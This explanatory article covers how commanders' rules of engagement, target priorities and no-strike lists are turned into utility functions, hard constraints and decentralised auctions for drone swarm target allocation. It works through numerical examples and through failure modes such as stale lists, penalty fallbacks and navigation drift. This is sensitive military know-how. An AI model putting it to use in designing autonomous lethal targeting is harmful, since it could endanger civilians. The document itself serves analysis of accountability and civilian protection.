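# Encoding Rules of Engagement and Commander Priorities as Utility Functions in Drone Swarm Target Allocation

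## What a commander fixes before launch and what a swarm settles afterwards

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate and divide tasks among themselves without an operator directing each one. When the tasks are attacks, deciding which drone attacks which target is called target allocation. Engineers commonly treat this as a calculation in which software scores each pairing of a drone with a target, using a formula called a utility function, and looks for the set of pairings with the best total. Commanders give their instructions as rules of engagement, which are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, against what and how forces may use force, along with rankings of targets, lists of protected places and limits on civilian harm. If a swarm is going to lose radio contact after launch, someone has to turn those orders into numbers and conditions beforehand. This is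 a technical problem because orders written for people change when they become software settings. It also raises the legal and moral question of whether the person who chose the settings has made a human decision about each attack that follows.

### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force tested an arrangement of this kind between December 2020 and May 2021 in a programme called Golden Horde. It fitted the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb already in service, with a radio, a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers and a processor running collaborative algorithms. These were bombs rather than drones, but the allocation problem is the same, since several weapons in the air must be matched to several targets on the ground without a person assigning them.

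On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two of the modified bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), the bombs linked up by radio and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The software checked the jammer against the rules of engagement, which the laboratory described as "a set of constraints preloaded by a mission planner". It ranked the jammer below other targets and selected the two ranked highest. An improper software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs came down on a failsafe location instead.

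So the allocation worked and the step after it failed. The bombs hit the failsafe location, a fallback that somebody had to load before take-off. In *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Scott called the test a partial success and said that the system selects only from set "plays" and cannot violate its defined rules of engagement. A play, a term borrowed from American football, is an established group behaviour that the weapons switch on or off when predefined conditions hold. Because of these limits, the Air Force called the bombs semi-autonomous. But Scott's "cannot" describes how the system is designed to work. Software applies a wrongly loaded rule just as it applies a correct one, and the first flight had just shown that a loading error can go uncorrected until a live release.

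The second test, on 19 February 2021, used four bombs and went better. The team had corrected the software fault and checked the new version in simulations that included the real hardware. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) reports that the bombs identified a pop-up target (one that appears during the mission), followed the predetermined rules, divided several targets among themselves and struck at coordinated times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Weapon Swarming Project Fares Better in Second Test* reports that the Air Force did not discuss what the targets were, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge how difficult it was to choose among them.

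In the last test, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs together, four from one aircraft and two from the other. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that two bombs struck a single location simultaneously and another two made synchronised strikes on two separate targets. A ground station also sent the group a message in flight directing it to a new high-priority target. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*, the test unit's own account, adds that the software used "pre-defined mission objectives" and an on-board playbook, and that the bombs hit every planned target. Of the three flights, this one least resembles a swarm out of contact, because a person on the ground could still change the commander's priorities after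 release.

Golden Horde went no further as a weapon, and the Air Force had never planned to use the modified bomb in real operations. General Arnold Bunch, who led Air Force Materiel Command, told reporters in June 2021 that the tests had been a success but that "in and of itself, we're not going to make a program of record", meaning a funded acquisition programme (*Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Work moved to a simulation environment called the Colosseum. In 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force technology official, said that Golden Horde was "coming to closure". In covering her remarks, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the programme would feed into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, but DefenseScoop's *AFRL's Skyborg program gearing up for final software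 demonstration* reported this only of its sister programme, Skyborg.

### How far fielded systems go in late 2026

Most of the combat evidence since then comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where a person usually still picks the target. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which an operator finds and designates a target and software takes over for the final seconds, holding its lock if jamming cuts the radio link. Both armies do this routinely. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon that drones with any autonomous functions appear to be a small percentage of the millions the two sides have deployed.

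Swarming software has mostly kept the same division of labour. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article on Ukrainian squads that use software from the company Swarmer, reports that the drones settle among themselves which attacks first and when. In *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, Rozouvan described for Janes a military exercise in which an operator spotted four vehicles, a feature called Pixel Lock marked them, and the drones then engaged on their own. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that American officials claimed a January 2026 demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, was the first "kinetic" swarm on American soil, meaning that it attacked simulated targets with live ordnance. Auterion, a drone-software company describing its own product, says that one operator in its Florida live-fire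 test commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets. It presents the test as a preview of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for Swarm Forge's second trial, in June, and said it would maintain human oversight. Janes describes a similar division for an eight-vehicle British test in April, with AI controlling the swarm in operations and humans deciding on lethal force.

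The evidence for the reported exceptions is weaker. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drone found a small Nvidia computer suited to AI software, and the examples recovered in late 2025 had no external communications equipment. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U can select and attack targets without an operator. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on wreckage held by one side in the war, and it concerns what the drone could do more than what it did in any particular attack. She is more doubtful about quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut two years ago, because other reports describe them as preprogrammed.

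The best documented case is the strike of 6 July 2026 on Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and an unencrypted module held code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Operators had sent the drones towards a petrol station, and the software probably picked out its propane tanks. The drone missed and hit an apartment building. Accounts differ on what counts as the target. McAuliffe considers this a less comprehensive form of autonomy because people chose the station, whereas the Hindustan Times reports that operators sent the drone to an area without designating any target. On either account, nothing published so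 far shows the drones dividing targets among themselves. Without radio traffic they had no obvious way to do so, and on this evidence they were not a swarm.

In a Swedish test in September 2026, the drone's software selected the target but relied on a map that a human had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

Jamming is the main reason to use drones that need no control link. Hindustan Times reported that both sides jam so heavily near the front line that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets. A drone without a link also does not give away its operator's position. But an operator with a working link can look at a picture, decline an attack or ask a superior, and can leave some decisions until the picture arrives. Without the link, the commander must make all of those decisions before launch, including what the drone should do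 if it finds no suitable target.

### The orders that need an answer in advance

In ordinary military practice, those answers are spread across several documents with different authors. Senior authorities set the rules of engagement. In the United States, the defense secretary approves standing rules for all forces, and the secretary and the combatant commanders, who run operations in each region of the world, add measures for a particular operation. Lower commanders may tighten the rules for their own troops but not loosen them. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, authorises the rules, and member states can hold their own contingents to stricter ones. Rules of engagement can be much stricter than the law of war, but they cannot permit anything it forbids.

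The target priority list is the commander's ranking of target types or named targets by importance. In a US joint operation, subordinate headquarters nominate targets, staff officers merge and rank the nominations, and the joint force commander approves the result or delegates the approval. NATO's procedure is much the same. The list shows what the commander would like destroyed first, but it doesn't authorize any attack. Even a target at the top still has to pass every other test.

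Two further lists remove targets or put conditions on them. The no-strike list names places and objects, such as hospitals, that forces may not attack, and in US practice the combatant command maintains it. The restricted target list covers legitimate targets that the commander wants handled in a particular way, such as a bridge that friendly troops will need next week or a telephone exchange that intelligence officers are listening to. The joint force commander approves its entries, though a higher headquarters can also impose them. A drone may have to spare both a hospital and the telephone exchange, but the exchange is off limits only for as long as the commander finds it useful.

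A collateral limit is the greatest expected civilian harm that a commander allows for an attack or an operation. US staffs estimate this harm by a standard method before a planned strike, and the operation's orders state how much a commander at each level may accept. Engagement criteria are the conditions of identity, behaviour, place and time that must hold before anyone uses force. The rules of engagement set some of these criteria, such as how certain a unit must be that a vehicle is what it seems to be. Commanders close to the fighting set others, and may tell a unit to hold fire until the leading vehicle has crossed a stream.

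Golden Horde's mission planner loaded a single set of constraints that the Air Force called "rules of engagement", although it also ranked the jammer below other targets. Using one name for both permissions and priorities does no harm in a bomb test on a range, but in an operation it obscures who decided what, because the permission to attack a radar and the preference for attacking it first may come from people several ranks apart.

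Some of these instruments also depend on the link that jamming removes. A commander can often ask a higher authority to approve a strike above the collateral limit, and an entry on the restricted list may require a named headquarters' approval before anyone attacks the target. People in contact with each other can follow such an order exactly as written. A swarm out of contact cannot ask for approval, so whoever prepares it must change the order beforehand, either forbidding the attack or allowing it under set conditions.

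### Scores, limits and auctions

A utility function gives every possible action or outcome a score so that the system can pick the highest. For a drone choosing among targets, a simple version multiplies the value of the target by the chance that this drone would destroy it, then subtracts penalties, such as one for the fuel burned on the way. A high enough target value can outweigh a penalty. Weights set how much each goal counts against the others, for example how much fuel saved is worth a given loss in the chance of success. Somebody has to choose these numbers, because no sensor on the drone can measure how much more a radar matters than a truck.

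A hard constraint, unlike a penalty, removes an action from consideration whatever its score, so an excluded target stays excluded even if it is the most valuable object on the battlefield. The two produce different behaviour only when a target is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. Until such a target appears, the software avoids the penalised action every time, and an observer could easily mistake the penalty for a prohibition. A threshold, a related device, is a minimum value that some quantity, such as the software's confidence that it has recognised a tank, must reach before an action becomes available.

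These pieces let one drone rank its own options, but three drones may all rank the same target first. One solution is a decentralised auction. Each drone scores the targets open to it and sends the scores to the others as bids. The highest bid wins the target, and the losing drones bid on other targets until the assignments stop changing. Every drone applies the same rule to the same messages, so they all arrive at the same division of targets if the messages get through. The drones need radio links with each other, but these are short and generally harder to jam than a long link back to an operator. The Air Force described Golden Horde in terms of plays rather than auctions, though the division of work is similar. People supply the permitted behaviours and the priorities, and the software matches weapons to targets once it has sensor readings.

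After launch, the swarm uses an auction to settle which drone goes where, in what order, and which targets to attack when there are more targets than drones. The commander sets the value of each type of target before launch, and the auction makes sense only if every drone carries the same values. If one drone takes off with last week's list, on which a certain type of vehicle still ranks near the top, it will outbid the others for that vehicle. The swarm will then attack something the commander has since moved to the bottom of the list, even though all its software is working correctly.

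## Target priority lists as bid values

A target priority list ranks targets, but a drone needs a number to bid. A ranking alone doesn't tell it how to compare a likely hit on a truck with an unlikely hit on a radar, or sending a second drone to the radar with sending a first drone to another target. The numbers usually come from a formula that operations researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce et al., 2026) states this formula for weapons that divide targets among themselves without a central computer.

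Each target has a value. For every weapon sent at a target, take the chance that the weapon fails to destroy it. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that the target survives the whole attack, and multiplying that by the target's value gives the value expected to survive. The best plan makes the total over all targets as small as possible:

minimise Σⱼ wⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i is assigned to target j and 0 otherwise. Each weapon can be assigned to at most one target. Mammadov and colleagues also add a cost for every weapon used, to avoid using an expensive missile on a cheap truck.

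The multiplication assumes that each weapon hits or misses independently. Four drones that share one wrong position for a radar will all miss it, so the formula overestimates the value of adding each drone after the first.

### A radar, a launcher and a truck

A hypothetical mission illustrates the formula. Four drones, each able to strike once, approach a radar worth 10, a rocket launcher worth 6 and a supply truck worth 2. The commander ranks the targets in that order. Each drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying any target it attacks.

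One drone sent against the radar removes 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 of expected value and leaves 4.0. A second drone removes 0.6 of what is left, which is 2.4, and a third removes 0.96. Each amount is a marginal gain, the value a drone adds given the drones already assigned.

| Target and value | First drone | Second drone | Third drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Launcher, 6 | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
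| Truck, 2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The four largest gains are 6.0, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.44, so two drones go to the radar, two to the launcher and none to the truck. This plan removes 13.44 of the 18 points. Picking the largest gains one after another gives the best possible plan here because the four drones are identical and the gains on each target shrink. With drones of different kinds, that shortcut can miss the best plan. The exact problem is then NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the numbers of drones and targets grow. Swarm software therefore looks for good plans that it can find quickly.

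Multiplying all three values by ten would leave this plan unchanged as long as drones cost nothing. Once each drone has a cost, the size of the values matters as well as their proportions. If a drone costs 1.5, the fourth one stays unused because it would add only 1.44. If the values were 100, 60 and 20, it would add 14.4 and be used.

### How the drones reach the plan without a centre

The best-known method for doing this by radio is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How designed for fleets of autonomous vehicles (*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, 2009). In its general form, the algorithm lets a vehicle take on several tasks in sequence, such as photographing three bridges. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) restates the steps before modifying them. Each vehicle keeps a bundle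 of the tasks it is currently winning and a path, which is the order in which it would carry them out. It also records the highest bid it has heard of for every task and the vehicle that made it, along with timestamps that show how fresh its information is.

In the auction phase, a vehicle's bid for a task is the amount its total score would rise if it inserted the task at the best point in its path. The vehicle can claim the task if its bid beats the highest one it knows of. It adds the claimable task with the highest bid to its bundle, recalculates its bids for the remaining tasks, and repeats until the bundle is full or it can no longer outbid anyone.

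In the consensus phase that follows, vehicles exchange records with neighbours in radio range. For each task, a vehicle adopts the neighbour's entry, clears its own if the information is unclear, or keeps its own if it is at least as recent. A vehicle that learns it has been outbid on a task gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the later gains on the assumption that it would do the lost one. The auction and consensus phases alternate until no two vehicles claim the same task.

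The proof that this process ends and the guarantee on its quality both require that marginal gains never grow. Under that condition, no vehicle can later beat the highest bid in the fleet, because no other bid can rise. News of that bid travels one radio hop per round, so every vehicle agrees on the award after enough rounds to cross the network. The same reasoning then applies to the next highest bid. According to Sao and colleagues, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks awarded times the number of hops across the network, provided the network keeps its shape, every vehicle stays connected, and the vehicles run their rounds in step.

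If the drones have accurate information, the auction's total score is guaranteed to be at least half of the best possible total. The reason is easiest to see when each drone takes one task. Each award uses up one drone and one task, which the ideal plan might have paired differently, so it rules out at most two of that plan's pairings. Neither was worth more than the award, because the award was the highest bid available at the time. The ideal plan is therefore worth at most twice as much as the auction's.

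The argument fails if the gain from each added drone can grow. Suppose two drones, each with a 0.6 chance of a hit, can attack the truck, worth 2, or a bunker worth 10 that falls only if both drones hit it. The first drone sent to the bunker gains nothing, and the second gains 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Bidding alone, each drone calculates a gain of 0 at the bunker and 1.2 at the truck. Both choose the truck, for a total of 1.68, which is less than half of the 3.6 they could have had. Raising the bunker's value doesn't help, because the gain from sending one drone there is zero whatever the bunker is worth.

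Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the score. In the invented mission, the optimum is 13.44, so the guarantee requires a score of at least 6.72. A plan that sent one drone to the radar, three to the truck and none to the launcher would score 7.87 and meet it. The auction would not produce that plan here, but commanders should know that a guarantee of "at least half of the optimum" allows such plans.

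The standard algorithm also gives each task to at most one vehicle, whereas the best plan for the radar uses two. One remedy is to split each target into places, so that "first drone on the radar" is a task worth 6.0 and "second drone on the radar" is a task worth 2.4. This works exactly when the drones are identical. Drone A takes the 6.0, B the 3.6, C the 2.4 and D the 1.44, with ties going to the lowest serial number, and the truck, worth 1.2, is left unassigned. The method fails with mixed drones because the correct bid for the second place depends on which drone holds the first. If the first drone has a 0.9 chance of destroying the radar, only 1.0 of expected value remains, and a second drone with a 0.6 chance adds 0.6 instead of 2.4. Mammadov and colleagues designed their algorithm to address this dependence.

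### One ranking, several attacks

Raise the truck from 2 to 3. The commander's list still reads radar, launcher, truck, but the first drone on the truck now gains 1.8, which beats the 1.44 from a second drone on the launcher. The fourth drone attacks the truck. The switch comes at a value of 2.4, where the two gains are equal, and nothing in the ranking shows on which side of 2.4 the truck belongs. Changing the radar's value has equally large effects:

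| Values of radar, launcher, truck | Drones sent to each | Chance of destroying the radar | Chance of destroying the launcher | Chance of destroying the truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| 10, 6, 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 84% | 60% | 60% |
| 16, 6, 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 94% | 60% | 0% |
| 100, 6, 2 | 4, 0, 0 | 97% | 0% | 0% |

All four rows obey the commander's list, but they differ on whether any drone attacks the truck and its driver, and on whether the launcher gets two drones or none. A ranking is enough when each target needs one weapon and every weapon is equally good against every target, since the software can then work down the list. The first Golden Horde flight was close to this case, with two bombs and the two highest-ranked targets. When the software has to choose between a second weapon on one target and a first weapon on another, somebody has to decide how much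 each target is worth, either by questioning the commander or by making up the values.

Commanders often give a different kind of instruction, such as "make sure of the radar, then do what you can." Suppose this means the swarm must reach a 90% chance of destroying the radar before anything else counts. Two drones give 84% and three give 93.6%, so three go to the radar and the fourth goes to the launcher. A radar value of 16 produces the same allocation in the third row of the table, but the rule and the value can give different allocations when the chance of a kill changes. If it drops to 0.5, three drones give only 87.5%, so the rule sends all four to the radar, while a value of 16 still sends the fourth to the launcher. If it drops to 0.4, even four drones reach only 87%, and the order does not cover this case. The planner has to decide beforehand whether all the drones should then attack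 the radar anyway or leave it and attack targets they can destroy.

The way a programmer writes the rule also matters. It could be written as a bonus, say 5 extra points for reaching 90% on the radar. The third drone on the radar would then add 5.96, more than the second drone's 2.4, so the gains would no longer shrink with each drone. With three drones instead of four, the auction assigns one to the radar for 6.0, one to the launcher for 3.6 and the last to the radar for 2.4. This leaves the radar at 84% and scores 12.0, while sending all three to the radar would have scored 14.36. The bonus never entered a bid because only a third drone on the radar could earn it, and the radar had only one when the launcher was up for bids.

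*Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (Leong, Cao and Teo, 2024) keeps the ranking intact in a different way. Its drones watch buildings after a disaster and divide the work using the bundle algorithm and an extension that lets several drones share a task. A drone's bid for a building is the building's priority, a whole number, plus one divided by the squared distance to it. Any squared distance below 1 counts as 1, so the distance term never exceeds 1. A drone therefore always bids more for a faraway building of priority 2 than for a nearby building of priority 1, and distance decides only between buildings of equal priority.

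The bids contain only the ranking of targets, but Leong and colleagues also give each building a capacity, the number of drones it may receive. In the invented mission, the capacities would determine how the drones are divided, as the values did before. With a capacity of two per target, the plan sends two drones to the first target, two to the second and none to the third. With a capacity of three, it sends three, one and none. The commander would still have to decide how many drones are enough for a radar before the launcher gets any. That may be easier than deciding what a radar is worth, and the answer is also visible in the orders.

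The estimated chance of a kill and the size of the swarm appear on no priority list, but either can also bring the truck into the attack. Because trucks are softer than radars, a technician might reasonably raise the estimate for trucks from 0.6 to 0.75. The first drone on the truck then gains 1.5, more than the launcher's 1.44, so the fourth drone attacks the truck even though the commander's values have not changed. If the estimate stays at 0.6 but the swarm has a fifth drone, the largest gain comes from sending that drone to the truck, 1.2 against 0.96 for a third drone on the radar. In this formula, a low value only delays an attack on the truck. With enough drones, the truck is always attacked unless its value is zero or the cost is larger than the gain.

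### Numbers in artillery software

Armies turned target priorities into numbers before drone swarms existed. The US Army's fire-support software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), matches reported targets to guns, mortars, ships and aircraft. A chapter of an older Army manual, *Targeting, Target Acquisition, and the Military Decision Making Process*, explains how AFATDS handled priorities, though later versions may differ.

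The staff give each category of target a weight between 0 and 100. They can also put types of target on a high-payoff list, which is for targets whose loss would most help the commander's plan. The software adds a high-payoff type's extra weight to the highest category weight in use. If the top category has 95 and the type receives 20, its total weight is 115. Any high-payoff type with a positive extra weight therefore ranks above every ordinary target, much as Leong and colleagues' whole numbers override distance.

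A "mission value" has four components: the weight of the target type, the ranking of the area where the target lies, the ranking of units for priority of fires, and whether the target is on call. The staff set how much each component counts. Each weapon system has a cutoff. In the manual's example, a mission has a value of 34 and the cutoffs are 30 for field artillery and 50 for naval guns, so the software considers the artillery and does not recommend the ships.

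One passage in the chapter says a mission's value must meet or exceed the cutoff, and another says it must be greater, so a mission worth exactly 30 passes under the first wording and fails under the second. Artillery officers could use the manual for years without noticing the difference, but the programmer had to pick one. The software also sets defaults. If an operator clears the table of target types and closes the window without sorting them again, each unassigned type is filed as ordinary, or as excluded if its whole category is excluded. An ordinary type takes its category's weight, so it can have a weight that nobody chose for it in particular.

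AFATDS shows that officers can work with numeric priorities, but its numbers would be risky to reuse in a swarm. AFATDS uses them to order fire missions and to test the missions against cutoffs, and the order is the same whether the top type has 115 or 1,150. The weapon-target formula treats the same numbers as amounts. If a planner copied over 115 for the radar, 95 for the launcher and 60 for the truck, the four largest gains would be 69 and 27.6 at the radar, 57 at the launcher and 36 at the truck. A drone would therefore attack the truck, which an officer who chose those weights to keep a queue in order would have had no reason to expect.

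### Where the bidding happens

In one of the largest field trials of a swarm, a central computer decided which vehicle won each auction. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, RISE, which Northrop Grumman built for a Pentagon research programme on swarms in urban combat. In November 2021 one person used it to control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. When the operator orders a manoeuvre, the software breaks it into jobs and announces them. Each vehicle bids based on its distance from the job, its battery, its condition and a few other factors, and the central software assigns the jobs.

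Taranta and colleagues had connected RISE to other teams' decentralised auctions, but they preferred central bidding because it gave them more control over the swarm, making it "abundantly clear when agents will take tasking" and which agents would take it. Their other main reason was to keep radio traffic low. Their first messaging system, a standard robotics package, had lost so much data with more than a few tens of vehicles that they wrote a replacement.

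Their preference fits a swarm in contact with its operator. The bid factors they name describe how well a vehicle suits a job, and the person who ordered the manoeuvre decides how important the job is. A swarm out of contact carries that importance on board as values. It could still use central bidding by making one drone the auctioneer, which would keep much of the clarity, but enemy fire could destroy that drone. Mammadov and colleagues object to central command nodes for this reason, calling them a single point of failure.

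To reduce the number of messages in decentralised bidding, Sao and colleagues recently proposed that a vehicle transmit only when its record of bids or winners has changed since the last round. In simulations with 5 to 50 vehicles in a square 100 metres across, this cut transmissions by up to 52%, and they prove that it keeps the original algorithm's guarantees. The proof assumes a stable, connected network. On a jammed network, a vehicle that transmits only changes gives up the chance to deliver a lost message by repeating it in the next round.

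Transmissions can reveal the drones' positions, which gives Mammadov and colleagues another reason to limit messages. In their algorithm, each drone lists every move that would improve the current plan, with its marginal gain, and sends the list to the others. Each drone then merges the lists and accepts the move with the largest gain. It removes every other move that uses the same drone or affects the same targets, because those gains are now out of date, then accepts the best remaining move, and so on. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the moves accepted in a round improve the plan by exactly the sum of their gains, so a drone can accept several at once without rechecking them. Rounds continue until no single move improves the plan. They report that in simulation the method produced better plans with less communication than two earlier algorithms.

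The drones begin merging only when lists from all participating drones have arrived, which looks fragile for a force under fire. The paper also assumes that no drone knows how many others there are, so if the enemy shoots one down mid-round, the others need a way to know when to stop waiting, such as a time limit.

The algorithm can also stop after a fixed number of rounds to save transmissions, which in the invented mission changes which targets are attacked. In the first round every drone offers 6.0 for the radar, 3.6 for the launcher and 1.2 for the truck. The drones accept A's move to the radar and discard all other offers for it, then do the same with B's move to the launcher. The largest remaining offer is C's 1.2 for the truck, which they accept, leaving D without a target. In the second round D joins A at the radar for a gain of 2.4, and C leaves the truck for the launcher, which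 improves the plan by 0.24. This produces the earlier plan of two drones on the radar, two on the launcher and none on the truck. If a planner allows only one round because of concern about detection, however, C attacks the truck and D attacks nothing, although the commander's ranking, the values and the kill chances are unchanged.

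## No-strike lists as hard constraints

A high enough value, or a large enough swarm, can bring any target on the priority list into the attack. The no-strike list is meant to rule that out for certain places, so software has to treat it as a hard constraint. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2016), an inquiry into an attack on an Afghan hospital, gives the US military's definition. The list covers places where commanders prohibit operations, "kinetic or non-kinetic", to avoid breaking international law or agreements, or harming relations with allies and local people. A constraint that blocks only warheads would therefore be incomplete, because the swarm could still jam the hospital's radios.

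### Areas, buffers and object classes

The simplest encoding is a forbidden area. Someone draws a hospital's outline on a map, and the software rejects any aim point inside it. A single coordinate is not enough, because a hospital compound can be 200 metres across and the coordinate may mark its front gate. A restricted target, such as a bridge that friendly troops need next week, can use a forbidden area with an end date, though the area may expire too early if the crossing is delayed.

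The fence has to extend beyond the building's walls because warheads spread fragments and drones' position estimates can be wrong. In the invented mission, a small hospital stands 300 metres from the rocket launcher, and the warhead can injure people up to 50 metres away. With exact position data, a fence 200 metres out from the hospital would be ample. But the enemy is jamming GPS, so each drone estimates its position from its own movements, and its errors add up as it flies. If the error can reach 2% of the distance flown, a drone may be 400 metres from its calculated position after 20 kilometres. Its software can then place an aim point 250 metres from the hospital, outside the fence, when the point is actually on the hospital roof.

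A buffer that allows for this is the blast distance plus the largest position error, or 50 metres plus 2% of the distance flown without GPS:

| Distance flown without GPS | Possible position error | Buffer needed | Launcher 300 m from the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 100 m | 150 m | Permitted |
| 10 km | 200 m | 250 m | Permitted |
| 15 km | 300 m | 350 m | Forbidden |
| 20 km | 400 m | 450 m | Forbidden |

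The 200-metre fence is no longer wide enough after 7.5 kilometres. A 450-metre fence protects the hospital for the whole flight but closes off about five times the area. In a city with many hospitals and schools, that might leave nothing to attack.

The planner also needs to know what "2%" means. Manufacturers often quote the error that half of all attempts stay within. If the 2% is such a figure and the errors are normally distributed, about one drone in sixteen will be more than 800 metres off after 20 kilometres. Few of those would come down on the hospital, since they could be off in any direction. But the constraint is absolute only for the position the drone calculates, so no buffer of a practical size brings the risk to zero.

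A drone whose camera recognises the launcher can steer onto it however wrong its map position is. But the drone still cannot tell from the map how close the launcher is to the hospital, so it would have to recognise the hospital too. A forbidden object class is a category that the software learns to identify and must not attack, such as ambulances or buildings that display a red cross or red crescent. Of these encodings, only this one can protect a moving ambulance or a field hospital that opened after launch.

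Software that recognises protected sites by their appearance misses those that look ordinary. A school can look like an office from the air. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan noted that the Geneva Conventions allow a civilian hospital to display the red cross emblem only if the state authorises it. A hospital may therefore have full legal protection but no emblem. Darkness and smoke can hide an emblem. An enemy could also illegally paint red crosses on its supply trucks, and the software would spare them.

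### Where the software applies the check

Planners can remove a protected target before the bidding starts. If they remove the launcher because it is inside the hospital's buffer, the largest remaining gains are 6.0 and 2.4 for the first two drones on the radar, 1.2 for one on the truck and 0.96 for a third on the radar. Three drones then go to the radar and one goes to the truck, which the original plan left alone. Protecting the hospital therefore puts the truck's driver under attack. The commander may accept this, but nobody would learn of it by reading the no-strike list.

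Removal lets people inspect the target list before launch, but the list reflects only the situation at that time. If the launcher starts the day in open country and then parks beside the hospital, it stays on the list. The list also omits targets that the drones discover in flight, so the software has to run the check again in the air.

Each drone can apply the no-strike check during the auction by bidding zero for a forbidden target. The check can then use that drone's own position error. A drone that has flown 10 kilometres without GPS may bid for the launcher, while one that has flown 15 kilometres without it must bid zero.

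But software may treat a score of zero as a low bid. If a drone can claim a target by matching the best bid so far, instead of having to exceed it, a bid of zero can win a target with no higher bid. Subtracting a penalty for each drone used causes a similar problem. With a penalty of 1.5, attacking the truck scores 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so a program that must give every drone a target would choose the forbidden launcher, which scores zero. Marking the pairing as unavailable is safer because it then has no score to compare.

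The auction also favors a drone whose no-strike list is out of date. Suppose three drones have the hospital on their lists and bid zero for the launcher, while the fourth took off with an older list and bids 3.6. The fourth drone wins, and under the ordinary rules the others accept the result. One remedy is to let any drone send a veto, which the others adopt and pass on as they would a higher bid. The swarm would then forgo a legitimate target whenever one drone's list contained a mistaken entry, but that is a much smaller harm than a strike the list prohibits.

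The check can run for the last time just before the drone dives or releases a weapon, when the drone predicts the point of impact and compares it with the forbidden areas. This can catch mistakes that arise after the auction, such as a drone locking onto the wrong building. It relies on the same position estimate as the earlier checks, so it needs the same buffer. By then, the other drones have committed to other targets, and the blocked drone may not have enough battery left to reach another one.

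### When nothing is permitted

By the time the drones have flown 20 kilometres, the radar, the launcher and the truck might all be inside no-strike buffers. The allocation program would then have no permitted targets to choose from, and would return an error or whatever default its programmer had set.

Engineers often keep optimisation software from failing in this way by turning hard constraints into heavy penalties whenever no solution exists. This is sensible for a delivery robot that has to cross a painted line to get round a parked van, but it would be disastrous for a no-strike list. If all three targets carry the same penalty, their order doesn't change, and the drones attack the radar as though the hospital weren't there. To prevent this, the options must always include a permitted action, and the software must be instructed to take it when everything else is forbidden.

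If the no-strike list rules out every available target, the drone needs a default action. A ground system could do nothing, but a drone in the air has to come down somewhere. If it returns, it needs enough battery for another 20 kilometres, and by the end its position estimate could be wrong by 800 metres while it carries a live warhead towards its own side. If it circles, a launcher parked beside a hospital may drive away and become a permitted target. The battery will still run out, so waiting needs a second default and a time limit that leaves enough charge to carry it out.

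The drone can also dive on a fallback point. The first Golden Horde bombs, which could not turn back or wait, did this. The same position error applies, so after 20 kilometres the fallback point needs about 450 metres of empty ground on every side. A planner can check the field on a satellite picture beforehand, but not whether a farmer will be working in it that afternoon.

Someone makes each of these choices before launch, and each affects how wide the buffers are likely to be. Forbidding a target may waste a one-way drone, which gives the planner a reason to keep the buffers small.

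### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, even though the hospital was on a no-strike list. The case shows that a correct entry on such a list can fail to affect an attack. Human crews and commanders made every decision, so the attack is not evidence of how well drones select targets.

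According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, the hospital had been on the no-strike list since 28 October 2014. MSF also sent the hospital's coordinates to US headquarters days before the strike, and staff emailed them to at least 35 people. The process for approving operations did not require anyone to consult the list, which was "available but not considered" for this operation. The gunship took off 69 minutes early without its usual briefing. A headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to a crew member but never confirmed receipt, and a communications system on the aircraft then failed. Investigators later examined the crew member's computer and found that the email had arrived the day after the strike.

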